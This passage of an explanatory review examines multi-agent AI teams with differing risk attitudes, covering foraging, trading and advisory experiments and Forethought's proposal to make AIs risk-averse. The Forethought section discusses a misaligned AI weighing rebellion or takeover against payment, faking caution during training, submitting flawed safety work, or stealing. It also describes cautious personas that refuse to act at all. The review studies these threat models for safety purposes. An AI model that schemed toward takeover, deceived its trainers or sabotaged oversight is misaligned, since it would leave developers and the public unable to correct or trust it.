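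Giving the most competent agents the most influence raised accuracy by 3.5 points on school maths and 5 points on a broad knowledge test, but made almost no difference on graduate-level science questions. Giving the least competent agents the most influence lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on the maths and 5.4 points on the knowledge test. Disagreement fell in both cases, to 42% and 15% of its original level respectively, so losing disagreement is fine if the agents who give way were wrong.

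That is hard to arrange for risk attitudes. A designer can find out which model is best at maths, but no risk attitude is best in every situation. In the $45 offer, a designer who gave either the cautious or the bold agent more influence in advance would be guessing which way the odds would move.

Letting influence depend on evidence is safer. Das and Roy found that agents gave weak or incorrect evidence more weight when it came from a high-status member. A rule that limited such updates when they conflicted with the available evidence recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

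Discussion can also improve answers. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time and uniform teams 42.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange, so longer debates mainly use more computation and give agents more chances to conform. Bertalanič and Fortuna found one gain with a newer reasoning model. Its copies scored 86% on the multiple-choice questions by voting before discussion and 90% after it, though the test had only 100 questions.

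### Judgments before and after discussion

These results are a further reason to collect the agents' votes before they talk. How much the order matters depends on the decision rule. In the earlier team of one bold, one neutral and one cautious agent, errors are independent and all three agents must approve an action. If they vote first, they approve the harmful action 0.2% of the time. If they talk first and an outvoted agent gives in 70% of the time, they approve it 6.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% under a majority vote. They also approve 76% of good actions instead of 41%, so an owner might prefer this result, but the agents no longer have the veto that the designer thought they had.

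The agents can still talk after the first vote. A refusal could stand unless someone produces a fact that the refusing agent lacked, such as proof that a backup exists. A second vote would record which agents changed their votes and why. If an agent dropped its refusal without a new fact, the refusal would still stand or a person would decide.

The designer should also check whether the agents keep their risk attitudes after a debate. The designer can offer each agent the same gambles, with the odds stated, before and after a discussion of some other decision. If the cautious agent's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of $100 rises from $38 to $49, the discussion has made it nearly risk-neutral. New evidence about the other decision could not explain the change, because the gamble's odds stayed the same.

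## Language-model teams given different risk attitudes

Very few experiments have given language models different attitudes to risk and then made them act together. In the most direct one, Okada and colleagues paired bold, neutral and cautious agents in a foraging game. Some simulated trading firms and advisory groups also contain agents with opposed attitudes or outlooks, but their designers were mostly testing something else.

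### Foraging in pairs

In the game, nine locations lie in a line with a predator at the far end. Each location is worth the square of its number in points, from 1 for the first to 81 for the ninth. If the predator attacks, the agent loses 10 points instead. Agents knew the rewards but had to learn from experience how often each of two predators attacked at each location.

Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each agent privately chose a location, and the game moved both to the midpoint of their choices, rounded up. For example, choices of 3 and 6 put both agents at location 5. Each agent then received the full reward or loss for that location.

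All the agents ran on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and differed only in the short persona in their instructions. There were 100 pairs of each of four kinds, plus 50 pairs without personas. The table gives average results per round. The figures for agents playing alone come from the second half of the solo rounds, when the agents had some experience of the predators.

| | Location | Caught by the predator | Points per member |
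|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent alone | 3.1 | 14.5% | 7.70 |
| Neutral agent alone | 4.5 | 26.6% | 12.09 |
| Bold agent alone | 7.2 | 58.1% | 14.68 |
| Bold and bold | 7.1 | 56.0% | 15.69 |
| Bold and neutral | 6.0 | 43.7% | 15.79 |
| Bold and cautious | 5.9 | 41.7% | 15.86 |
| Cautious and neutral | 4.3 | 25.5% | 11.48 |
| Two agents without personas | 4.2 | 23.3% | 11.40 |

Replacing one of two bold agents with a cautious one cut the capture rate by 14 percentage points and kept the reward about the same. This is the strongest experimental evidence so far for mixing risk attitudes. But a neutral agent did almost as well as the cautious one, and the small difference could be due to chance.

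The safest of the four combinations, cautious and neutral, contained no bold agent. These pairs earned 4.4 fewer points per round than the bold and cautious pairs, and the predator caught them 16 fewer times per 100 rounds, so they gave up about 27 points for each capture avoided. The rewards already include the 10-point penalty for a capture, so an owner should prefer the safer pair only if each capture does more than 27 points' worth of other harm. Captures did no other harm in this game. A member of a bold and cautious pair earned more in an average round than it lost in a capture, so there were no severe losses for the mix to prevent.

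The game's rules explain most of the mixed pairs' success. Moving from location 6 to location 7 raises the reward from 36 points to 49, but the bold pairs escaped so much less often that they earned no more overall. Any partner that pulled a bold agent back would therefore have reduced its captures without lowering its earnings. The reward also depended only on the pair's joint location, so a bold agent at 8 and a cautious one at 4 received the same reward and faced the same chance of an attack as two moderate agents at 6. The experiment had no uniform pair that foraged around location 6, so it shows only that moderate foraging did better than bold foraging in this game, and that mixing risk attitudes is one way to produce moderate foraging.

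There were no pairs of two cautious or two neutral agents either. The closest substitute is the pairs of agents without personas, because those agents foraged almost like the neutral ones when alone. These pairs did about as well as the pairs of one cautious and one neutral agent, so mixing brought no visible benefit in that comparison.

### How cautious the cautious agents were

Okada and colleagues labelled one persona averse, but its wording described a risk-neutral agent, one that weighs gains and losses evenly and treats the choice with the highest average payoff as the best. Agents with this persona still kept well back and, when acting alone, earned about half as much as the bold agents.

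The researchers had chosen their personas based on how the agents behaved. They fitted each agent's choices with a formula that raises every reward and loss to the power θ. When θ is 1, an 81-point reward counts about eight times as much as a 10-point loss. The cautious agents had an average θ of 0.33, at which the reward counts only twice as much as the loss. The bold agents had a θ of 1.40, at which it counts about 19 times as much. The "neutral" agents were also somewhat cautious by this measure, with a θ of 0.70.

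Some of the difference may come from what the agents believed about the predators. An agent that stays near the start seldom sees what happens further forward, so it may keep overestimating the danger there. The formula is meant to separate learning from attitude, but the fitted learning rates also differed between personas, from 0.94 for the cautious agents to 0.45 for the bold ones.

Okada and colleagues also tested two personas that did call for caution, but dropped both because the agents became useless. One persona described the agent only as generally seeing risk-taking as unwise and leaning towards the safer option. All 50 agents that received it stayed at location 1 in every round. If such an agent had been paired with a bold one at location 7, the midpoint rule would have put the pair at location 4, close to where neutral agents already went. A mild-sounding instruction to be careful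 could therefore produce an agent that never acts, and averaging its choices with a bold agent's would hide the fault.

### Who gives way

Once the members of a pair started playing together, they moved towards each other, and the cautious agents moved further. On average, the cautious agents moved forward by 0.67 of a location, while the bolder ones moved back by 0.36. In a companion study of 764 people playing the same game (Deng, Garg and Mobbs, PNAS, 2026), however, the bolder members moved further, by 0.54 compared with 0.34 for the cautious members.

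This made the bold and cautious pairs bolder than their members' solo choices would suggest. The midpoint of those choices was 5.2, but in the paired rounds the members' average choice rose to 5.7, and rounding up raised the pair's choice to 5.9. A cautious agent added to limit risk-taking will probably limit it less the longer it is used.

A cautious agent may have been sensible to give way to its bold partner. It earned 7.70 points per round alone, and the partner took it to places with twice the reward. It could see those results in its record of past rounds, and Okada and colleagues found that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their rewards. The shift may therefore reflect better information about the predators as much as a loss of caution.

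Agents also adjusted to their partners less than people did. From one round to the next, people moved about 37% of the way towards their partner, while agents moved only 8%. Agents also showed no detectable response to their partner's latest move. If a cautious agent retreated after detecting a new danger, its bold partner would probably carry on much as before, and the midpoint rule would move the pair back only half as far as the cautious agent had retreated.

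The pairs never faced distribution shift, which is the main reason for wanting a mixed team, because the agents were told in the paired rounds that attack patterns had not changed. The results also come from a single model, and other models might respond differently to the same personas.

After each round, the agents rated their own share of the credit or blame. The bolder member of a pair claimed 66% of the credit for successes but only 57% of the blame for captures. If a supervising agent used these ratings to decide which agent to trust, it would tend to favour the bolder one.

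### Risk reviewers in trading firms

In TradingAgents, the simulated trading firm described at the start, none of the three risk reviewers has a vote or a veto. After they debate, the fund manager alone decides what to change and how much the conservative reviewer's objections count. In an earlier debate, a bullish and a bearish researcher argue over the analysts' reports, and a facilitator picks the stronger case.

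Xiao and colleagues tested the firm on share prices from the first three months of 2024. It returned between 23% and 27% on Apple, Google and Amazon shares, and its worst fall from a peak was 2.1%. They credit the reviewers' debates with keeping losses small. However, they compared the firm only with buying and holding the shares and with four simple trading rules, not with a version of the firm without reviewers, so the test can't show what the reviewers contributed. On each of the three shares, at least one of the simple rules had a smaller worst fall than the firm.

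Tests on past prices need careful handling. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems whose trades researchers had evaluated in simulated or live markets. For only 50 of these systems, the researchers reported splitting their data so that later information could not leak into earlier decisions, and for only 47 they reported trading costs.

A live test avoids the first of these problems. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a team based on the same trading-firm design for two months in 2025, alongside a single agent that kept a memory of its past trades. Both systems ran on five language models in turn. In the table, the first figure is the total return from following the majority of the five models each day, and the second is the worst fall from a peak.

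| Asset | Buy and hold | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% / 6.3% | 29.1% / 8.4% | −0.4% / 9.0% |
| BioMarin | −6.9% / 15.0% | −5.5% / 13.6% | 1.2% / 6.7% |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% / 12.0% | −2.2% / 9.7% | −7.3% / 11.5% |
| Ethereum | 18.6% / 20.2% | −2.0% / 28.8% | −9.9% / 14.6% |

The team earned less than the single agent on three of the four assets. Its worst fall was about half as large as the single agent's on two assets and slightly larger on the other two. Two months and four assets are too few to settle which system is safer. The systems also differed in much more than their risk reviewers, so this test doesn't isolate the reviewers' effect.

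A review stage does not always prevent a severe loss. When the team ran on GPT-4.1, it lost 38.7% trading Tesla over two months in which the shares rose 46.9%. With the same roles, the team gained 21.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the underlying model mattered a great deal.

Another team in the test had sixteen specialised agents, including several that imitated famous investors such as Ben Graham, with managers to combine their signals. Despite the agents' different characters, the team made the same trades and earned exactly the same return on each asset whichever of the five models it used, including a 29.2% loss on Tesla. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to how the managers combine the signals.

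### Hawks, doves and a change in the market

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Macro Economists in the Machine*. They gave two agents the same data and let them adjust the same portfolio of 15 funds, most of them invested in commodities. The hawkish agent's instructions emphasised inflation and high interest rates, and the dovish agent's emphasised jobs and growth. The agents therefore had different priors about the economy rather than different attitudes to risk. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, each reviewed the other's proposal and could revise its own. The system then averaged the two proposals.

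Over 124 weeks, the debating pair and the hawkish agent alone each had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 0.57, compared with 0.56 for the dovish agent alone and 0.53 for a fixed rule using the same data. The pair's ratio was only 0.001 above the average for the two agents, and its worst fall, 9.40%, lay between theirs. Wang and colleagues conclude that debate mainly protects an owner who doesn't know which outlook to choose, and in this case a wrong choice would have done very little harm.

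Economic conditions also changed during the test, from high interest rates in late 2023 to slowing inflation with steady growth in 2024 and 2025. The hawkish agent's Sharpe ratio was −1.33 in the first period and 0.86 in the second, while the dovish agent's was −1.32 and then 0.85. The argument for mixing depends on one member doing well when another does badly, but here both did badly in the first period and well in the second. The agents often disagreed only slightly about what to buy, and the shared portfolio rules limited how far either could depart from a standard allocation.

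Those shared rules also contained the only setting for risk attitude. When Wang and colleagues reran every strategy with tighter limits on funds that depend on economic growth, the hawkish agent's ratio fell by 0.01, the dovish agent's rose by 0.01, and the debate's stayed the same. Changes this small are a poor basis for choosing between risk attitudes.

### Whether simulated traders take risks together

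Traders can differ on paper and still add to the same danger. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied simulations that ended in extreme events, such as violent swings in a market of ten traders. They estimated how much each action had contributed by replaying the simulation many times with different sets of actions replaced by safe ones. They then scored how far the agents pushed risk in the same direction at each step:

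score = |sum of the agents' contributions| / sum of the contributions' absolute sizes

The score is 1 if all the agents raise risk or all of them lower it, and 0 if their contributions cancel out. The score averaged between 0.25 and 0.35 in the simulated market, depending on the language model. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents tend to raise and lower risk together.

The market results only weakly support that conclusion. Ten traders whose contributions were equal in size and independent in direction would score about 0.25 by chance, and unequal contributions would raise that chance score. The evidence is stronger in their simulated social network, where 20 agents scored between 0.42 and 0.73, against an equivalent chance score of about 0.18. All the measured scores come from runs that ended in an extreme event, so they do not show how agents behave in ordinary runs.

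A second finding, more relevant to mixed teams, is that a few traders caused most of the market's risk. In one run the researchers examined closely, the most dangerous trader had instructions to pursue short-term gains, while the least dangerous had a long-term strategy. Replacing the ten most dangerous of the roughly 270 actions in an average run with safe ones cut the final risk by 51% to 78%. Calm traders in the same market had not cancelled out the reckless ones. An owner in that position would do better to restrain the few reckless agents than to add cautious ones.

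### The lone adviser who liked the gamble

In the trading experiments, it is hard to tell whether an agent gives up its attitude to risk or only loses the argument. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier to tell, because its agents answered a private survey after each discussion. The researchers recreated advisory groups from an experiment with people. Each agent ran on GPT-4o with a persona based on a real person's survey answers, including that person's attitude to risk.

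In one task, the group chose between two responses to an epidemic threatening 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, so both would save 200 on average. In one group of five, four advisers preferred the certain option and the fifth, whose persona was comfortable with risk, preferred the gamble. The fifth adviser argued for ways to improve the odds over several rounds, while the others showed growing impatience to finish. It went along with the group's choice but still chose the gamble in the private survey.

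So the lone bold adviser gave in without changing its mind. Its attitude had no effect on the decision, which depended on the middle answer of the five. One cautious adviser among four bold ones would also have had no effect under the same rule.

The researchers selected this single transcript, but their wider figures also indicate that members often kept their attitudes to this gamble. They measured disagreement by the variance of members' final answers, counting one option as 0 and the other as 1. A four-to-one split in a group of five has a variance of 0.2. Simulated groups of equals averaged 0.203 on the epidemic task, compared with 0.130 for matching human groups. Part of that gap may come from the survey, because people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision instead of their own. But simulated groups with a leader also disagreed more than human groups with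 a leader on this task, and the human advisers in those groups reported their own views.

On two other tasks, one about an adversary's intentions and one about a trade proposal, simulated advisers disagreed less than people did. The agents had instructions to stay in character, and a persona with a stated attitude to risk gives an agent a clear position on a gamble but may give it much less guidance on whether a ship sank by accident. Agents with different risk attitudes could therefore keep disagreeing about whether to take a gamble with stated odds, but agree too readily when they have to estimate the odds themselves.

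Zhu and colleagues also found that variety in members' backgrounds, dispositions or political attitudes had no consistent effect on how much wording swayed a group, though the estimates for simulated groups were imprecise. Both human and simulated groups were more willing to gamble when the epidemic's outcomes were described as lives lost instead of lives saved, although the facts were the same. The wording seems to have pushed different members in the same direction, much as a shift that distorts everyone's evidence would.

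Leaders were also hard to sway. In a discussion of a trade proposal from China, sceptical advisers persuaded the leader to add strict enforcement terms, but the leader ended up supporting the deal more strongly than any of them. Zhu and colleagues describe this as typical of the leaders in the transcripts they read. If the fund manager in TradingAgents behaves similarly, its attitude to risk could matter more than those of its three reviewers.

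### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a mixed team with a uniform team of the same average attitude, before and after the odds change. The foraging game could support this comparison with a few changes.

The two identical agents in the uniform pair would need to match the bold and cautious pair's joint location, captures and rewards while conditions stayed the same. Matching behaviour is safer than averaging the fitted values of θ, because equal changes in θ may not produce equal changes in behaviour. Finding a suitable moderate agent would take some work, because its θ would probably lie between 0.70 and 1.39, and none of the eight personas Okada and colleagues tried produced a value in that range.

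Once the pairs had settled, the researchers would change the attack rates without telling the agents. Attacks would become more common in some runs, where caution would help, and rarer in others, where it would lose points. A third set of runs would keep the old rates, to show how much the pairs would have changed anyway. Before each choice, every agent would estimate the chance of an attack, so that the researchers could distinguish differences in risk attitude from differences in belief.

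Under the midpoint rule, the two kinds of pair would start the shift at the same average location, so most of any difference between them would have to come from how quickly their members adjusted. The experiment should therefore also test other rules, such as going to the less advanced of the two choices, in effect a veto. The uniform pair would have to be matched again for each rule. With a veto, for example, a pair with one bold and one cautious member would forage near location 3 or 4, so a fair comparison would need a uniform pair that also foraged there.

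The game would also need losses that a pair could not easily recover from. For example, an attack beyond location 6 could wipe out all of a pair's points and end its run. With 100 pairs of each kind and as much variation as in the original experiment, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 3.4 percentage points in ordinary capture rates. Wipe-outs would be rarer, so comparing their rates would take many more pairs.

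## The alternative of making every agent equally cautious

The fifth premise of the argument for mixing is that a mixed team does better than the alternatives, the most obvious of which is a uniformly cautious team. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the fullest case for making all AI systems cautious. It argues that developers should train AI systems to treat resources, such as money and computing time, as having diminishing value, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Such a system would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

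### Paying an AI not to rebel

Their main concern is misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers never intended. Suppose an AI only wants to make paperclips. If it pursues that goal openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control. The developers could pay it to behave, but a risk-neutral AI that thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return.

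A cautious AI would settle for far less. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which is the economists' name for the attitude in the exponential formula. The utility of having wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

and it never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. If the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability q and otherwise leave it with nothing, rebelling is worth at most q. Cooperating in return for a payment x, which the AI expects to receive with probability p, is worth p(1 − e^(−ax)). The AI is therefore sure to cooperate if

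x > −(1/a) ln(1 − q/p)

The table gives the payment needed, rounded up to whole dollars, when a is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success.

| AI's estimate of the chance that the payment arrives | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | no payment is enough |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 100% | $70 |

If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with a = 0.000001 would want about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for a very capable worker.

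As the top row shows, the scheme fails once the AI considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment, and a larger offer doesn't help. Forethought accepts that this may happen with extremely powerful systems and hopes that developers can first buy useful safety work from weaker ones. The scheme also fails if the AI only pretended to be cautious during training, or if caution learned from small gambles fades at enormous stakes, as it partly did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

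More caution isn't always safer. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. An AI with risk aversion a = 0.01 would cooperate, but one a little over seven times as cautious would steal, because $10 gives it more than half its maximum possible utility. Forethought also warns against this kind of caution in an AI whose only goal is to maximise human welfare, because it might disobey a very beneficial instruction to avoid a tiny added risk of disaster.

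The choice of formula matters for a team of copies. Take an agent that starts with nothing and whose utility is the square root of its money. An even chance of $100 is worth only $25 to it, so it prefers a sure $40. But ten independent gambles of this kind are together worth $486 to it, more than a sure $400. Ten copies that all cared about their combined winnings might therefore agree to gamble, although each would refuse alone. An agent with a = 0.01 values the ten gambles at $380, exactly ten times the value of one, and still refuses. (The members of the syndicate did become bolder together, but only because each received a share of the total.)

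### Caution about money and caution about reward

Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "risk-averse" to describe an agent that is cautious about its return, the score that training uses to adjust the agent. Forethought distinguishes this from caution about acquiring money or power, because an agent can avoid uncertain scores without being cautious about acquiring either.

Under one of Forethought's training methods, an AI can be neutral about risks to its score but cautious about risks to its pay. The developer pays the AI during training and sets the payments so that every point of score adds the same utility. If a is 0.01 and each point adds 0.1 utility, the first point earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the third $13.35. An AI that maximises its average score is indifferent between one sure point and an even chance of two points or none. It is therefore indifferent between a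 sure $10.54 and a gamble worth $11.16 on average.

### One bold agent is enough

Forethought's argument is about individual AIs, so applying it to a mixed team is an inference. If one misaligned agent can do the damage alone, the team's safety depends on how cautious its boldest member is. Suppose a cautious, a neutral and a bold agent are all misaligned, and their owner offers each $394. The offer wins over the cautious agent, but the other two have as much reason to rebel as before. Adding more cautious agents doesn't change that, unless their job is to watch the bold one.

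When a single failure is enough to cause disaster, variety among the agents also becomes a disadvantage, because the designer wants any failures to happen together. Suppose three agents each choose the safe option 70% of the time, like the best-trained models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. All three choose safely only 34% of the time if their failures are independent, but 70% of the time if they are copies that always fail together.

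If damage can happen only when every agent cooperates, any agent can prevent it by refusing, so one reliably cautious agent is enough. Making the others equally cautious would provide backups.

### Objections to making every agent cautious

One critic, commenting on Forethought's proposal, argues that an owner can only buy work as good as the owner can measure. An AI hired to do safety research could hand over a plausible but flawed plan and still get paid. Forethought suggests delaying payment until people can judge the work, auditing parts of it in depth, or having a different model criticise it. A five-year delay would raise the $394 payment to about $633. The AI must still think that good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work or rebellion is to succeed. Caution makes honest work cheap to buy, but people must eventually be able to recognise that work.

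Making the agents bolder wouldn't fix this. Suppose solving a research problem would cut an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought calculates that a cautious AI would do the work for about $2, while a risk-neutral one would require almost 2% of the universe.

A different commenter sees a use for bold AIs. A risk-neutral AI might try to seize control while it was still likely to fail, whereas a cautious one might wait until it was almost certain to win. A failed attempt would warn the public and give researchers a confirmed case to study. The reply in the same discussion is that a risk-neutral AI might need more than a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a serious risk to run on purpose. Developers could instead give a cautious AI some money and see what it buys. The commenter doubts that this would alarm people as much as a failed takeover, which seems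 right. The commenter also worries that a very cautious schemer would refuse all deals.

Even so, the commenter on balance prefers cautious AIs, but suggests that a mix might be ideal if researchers used the risk-neutral ones in experiments. That is a reason to keep risk-neutral AIs in a guarded laboratory and make every agent in the deployed team cautious.

The critic who raised the measurement problem also points out that some jobs require taking risks, and that an AI running a company with trillions of dollars can't avoid taking risks with that money. Forethought replies that the caution applies to the AI's own resources. It compares the AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but whose bonus encourages them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

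A simple commission can be enough to make a cautious agent take the risks a risk-neutral owner wants. Suppose an agent with a = 0.01 receives 0.5% of what its owner earns. If the owner can have either an even chance of $100 or a sure $45, the agent stands to receive either an even chance of 50 cents or a sure 22.5 cents. The agent is practically risk-neutral over such small sums, so it gambles. At much larger stakes, its bonus would have to grow faster than the owner's profit to keep it neutral. Most current agents aren't paid, so their designers would have to set their attitude to the owner's money through instructions or training. Either way, agents can all be equally cautious about acquiring resources for themselves and still take the risks their jobs require.

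### How cautious agents cope when conditions change

The evidence on caution under distribution shift concerns the kind of caution used in reinforcement learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) trained a single agent to make deliveries on a five-by-five grid. Items appeared at random and vanished after ten steps. The agent lost 1 point for each move and earned 15 for each delivery. The researchers trained it on one pattern of likely item locations, then tested it on eleven others. They used the familiar exponential formula for risk attitude, but applied it to the agent's total score.

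They compared every agent with the simple rule of going for the most profitable item within reach. The table shows how much each method improved on this rule without training on the new pattern, as a share of the improvement that an agent trained on that pattern could achieve.

| Training method | Share of the achievable gain on new patterns |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20% |
| Cautious about the score | up to 53% |
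| Extra reward for varied actions (entropy regularization) | up to 60% |
| Many training items moved to random locations | about 60% to 80% |

Caution clearly helped on new patterns, and it also improved performance on the original one. But when the researchers made the agent too cautious, its performance collapsed. Entropy regularization did slightly better than caution on new patterns but worse on the original one, and combining the two brought no further gain. Varied training data helped most on new patterns, but it requires control over the training environment. For a designer who has that control, varying the agents' training data looks more promising than varying their risk attitudes. The experiment is weak evidence about severe losses, because an agent could not lose more than a point on any single move.

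*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a mixed group. Five agents played a game in which each one's costs depended on the others' decisions and on a random factor. Each agent had only 6 to 20 samples of that factor and prepared for bad cases beyond those samples. A setting called ρ controlled how far those cases could differ from the samples, so a higher ρ made an agent more cautious. The researchers then changed the averages and spreads of the random factors and calculated the group's total cost on 3,000 new samples.

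In one set of runs, all five agents began with ρ between 0.05 and 0.15. Setting one agent's ρ to 2 lowered the group's overall costs, and setting two agents' ρ to 2 lowered them further. Raising everyone's caution also made the outcomes more robust.

The apparent benefit of combining two very cautious agents with three bolder ones could come from the mix or from the extra caution, and the experiment can't separate the two. The average ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.49 with one very cautious agent and to 0.875 with two, but there was no comparison group with all five agents at 0.875. The two cautious agents also had the most data, and caution here means distrusting that data, which is closer to a prior than to a risk attitude. The agents were also rivals rather than teammates, and in a market game, holding back may help everyone simply by weakening competition.

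### Where uniform caution goes wrong

If every agent is cautious, they may all miss the same opportunity. In the running example, three copies of the cautious agent would do so if the chance of winning rose to 90%.

A designer could create this problem without noticing. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who lets a model manage a small sum before trusting it with the whole portfolio. That test could mislead the manager, because frontier models tend to grow more cautious as the stakes rise. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash discounted gambles by about 5% when the average payout was $10 and about 15% when it was $10 million. At the larger scale, every copy of either model would prefer a sure $8.6 million to a gamble worth $10 million on average.

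Uniform caution can also cause losses in a market. Suppose ten agents hold the same share, and each sells once the price has fallen by a set limit. Each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. If all the limits are 5%, an initial fall of 5% makes everyone sell, and the total fall is 15%. If the limits are 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, the same initial fall makes only the first agent sell, and the price stops falling at 6%. But with limits of 5%, 6%, 7% and so on, each sale triggers the next and the price again falls by 15%.

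This is a good argument for different thresholds, but they have to be spaced well. A designer who controls all ten agents can set their limits directly instead of relying on different risk attitudes to produce suitable gaps. When the agents belong to different owners, nobody may be able to set all the limits, so natural variety between owners is more valuable.

Giving every agent the same risk attitude would serve many users badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that most people are at least moderately risk-averse but differ considerably, and they examine how to calibrate an agent to its user. In the $45 offer, a cautious agent costs a risk-neutral user $5 on average. A risk-neutral agent working for a cautious user gives up a sure $45 for a gamble that the user values at only $38.

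However, matching agents to users makes teams differ from one another, while the agents within each team may all have the same risk attitude. A user's preference should also count only up to a point. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that agents calibrated to reckless users could threaten other people and do harm for which nobody is accountable. Even if a user reasonably chooses to gamble with their own savings, their agent isn't entitled to take risks with someone else's database.

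### Setting caution by role

A compromise is to make agents bold when they search for ideas and can easily undo mistakes, and cautious when they take irreversible actions. For example, one agent might test ways to make a service cheaper, where each test costs $20 and a successful one saves $500. Another agent decides whether to make a permanent change that would earn $500 but might destroy data worth $50,000. The exponential formula gives the thresholds for both decisions.

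| Agent | a | Chance of success needed to run a test | Highest accepted chance of destroying the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.01 | 18% | practically zero |
| Slightly cautious | 0.0001 | 4.1% | 0.03% |
| Neutral | 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Bold | −0.01 | 0.15% | 99% |

Neither the cautious agent nor the bold one would search well. The cautious agent would reject a test that has a 10% chance of success and gains $30 on average, and the bold agent would keep spending $20 on ideas that almost never work. In a search role, so-called boldness is usually just neutrality about small losses.

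The slightly cautious agent can do both jobs. It is nearly neutral about a $20 test but roughly 30 times stricter than a neutral agent when the data is at risk. So this division of roles may require only one risk attitude, along with an accurate estimate of the loss each mistake would cause.

Roles therefore differ from the original proposal, in which agents with different attitudes face the same decision. If the bold agent in a mixed team can make the permanent change alone, it will accept almost any danger to the data. With roles, the threshold depends on the action, so replacing one agent with another in the same role doesn't change the threshold. Separate agents can still be useful, because language models don't follow the formula closely and a designer can test each agent on its own job. The designer can also deny the searcher permission to do anything irreversible, which protects the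 data even if the searcher is reckless.

Giving agents different roles also creates a problem, because a searcher that produces many proposals gives the cautious agent many chances to approve a harmful one. If the cautious agent approves 2.3% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of approving at least one out of 100. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, with many proposals in place of many agents, and the remedy is again a stricter threshold as the number grows.

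The designer also has to judge which actions are reversible. A test that sends customer data to another company can't be undone, even if it costs little to run. Waiting can be irreversible too, as when two cautious agents each leave a fault alone because neither trusts the other to help repair it. An agent in the cautious role therefore needs to compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting, instead of assuming that waiting is risk-free.
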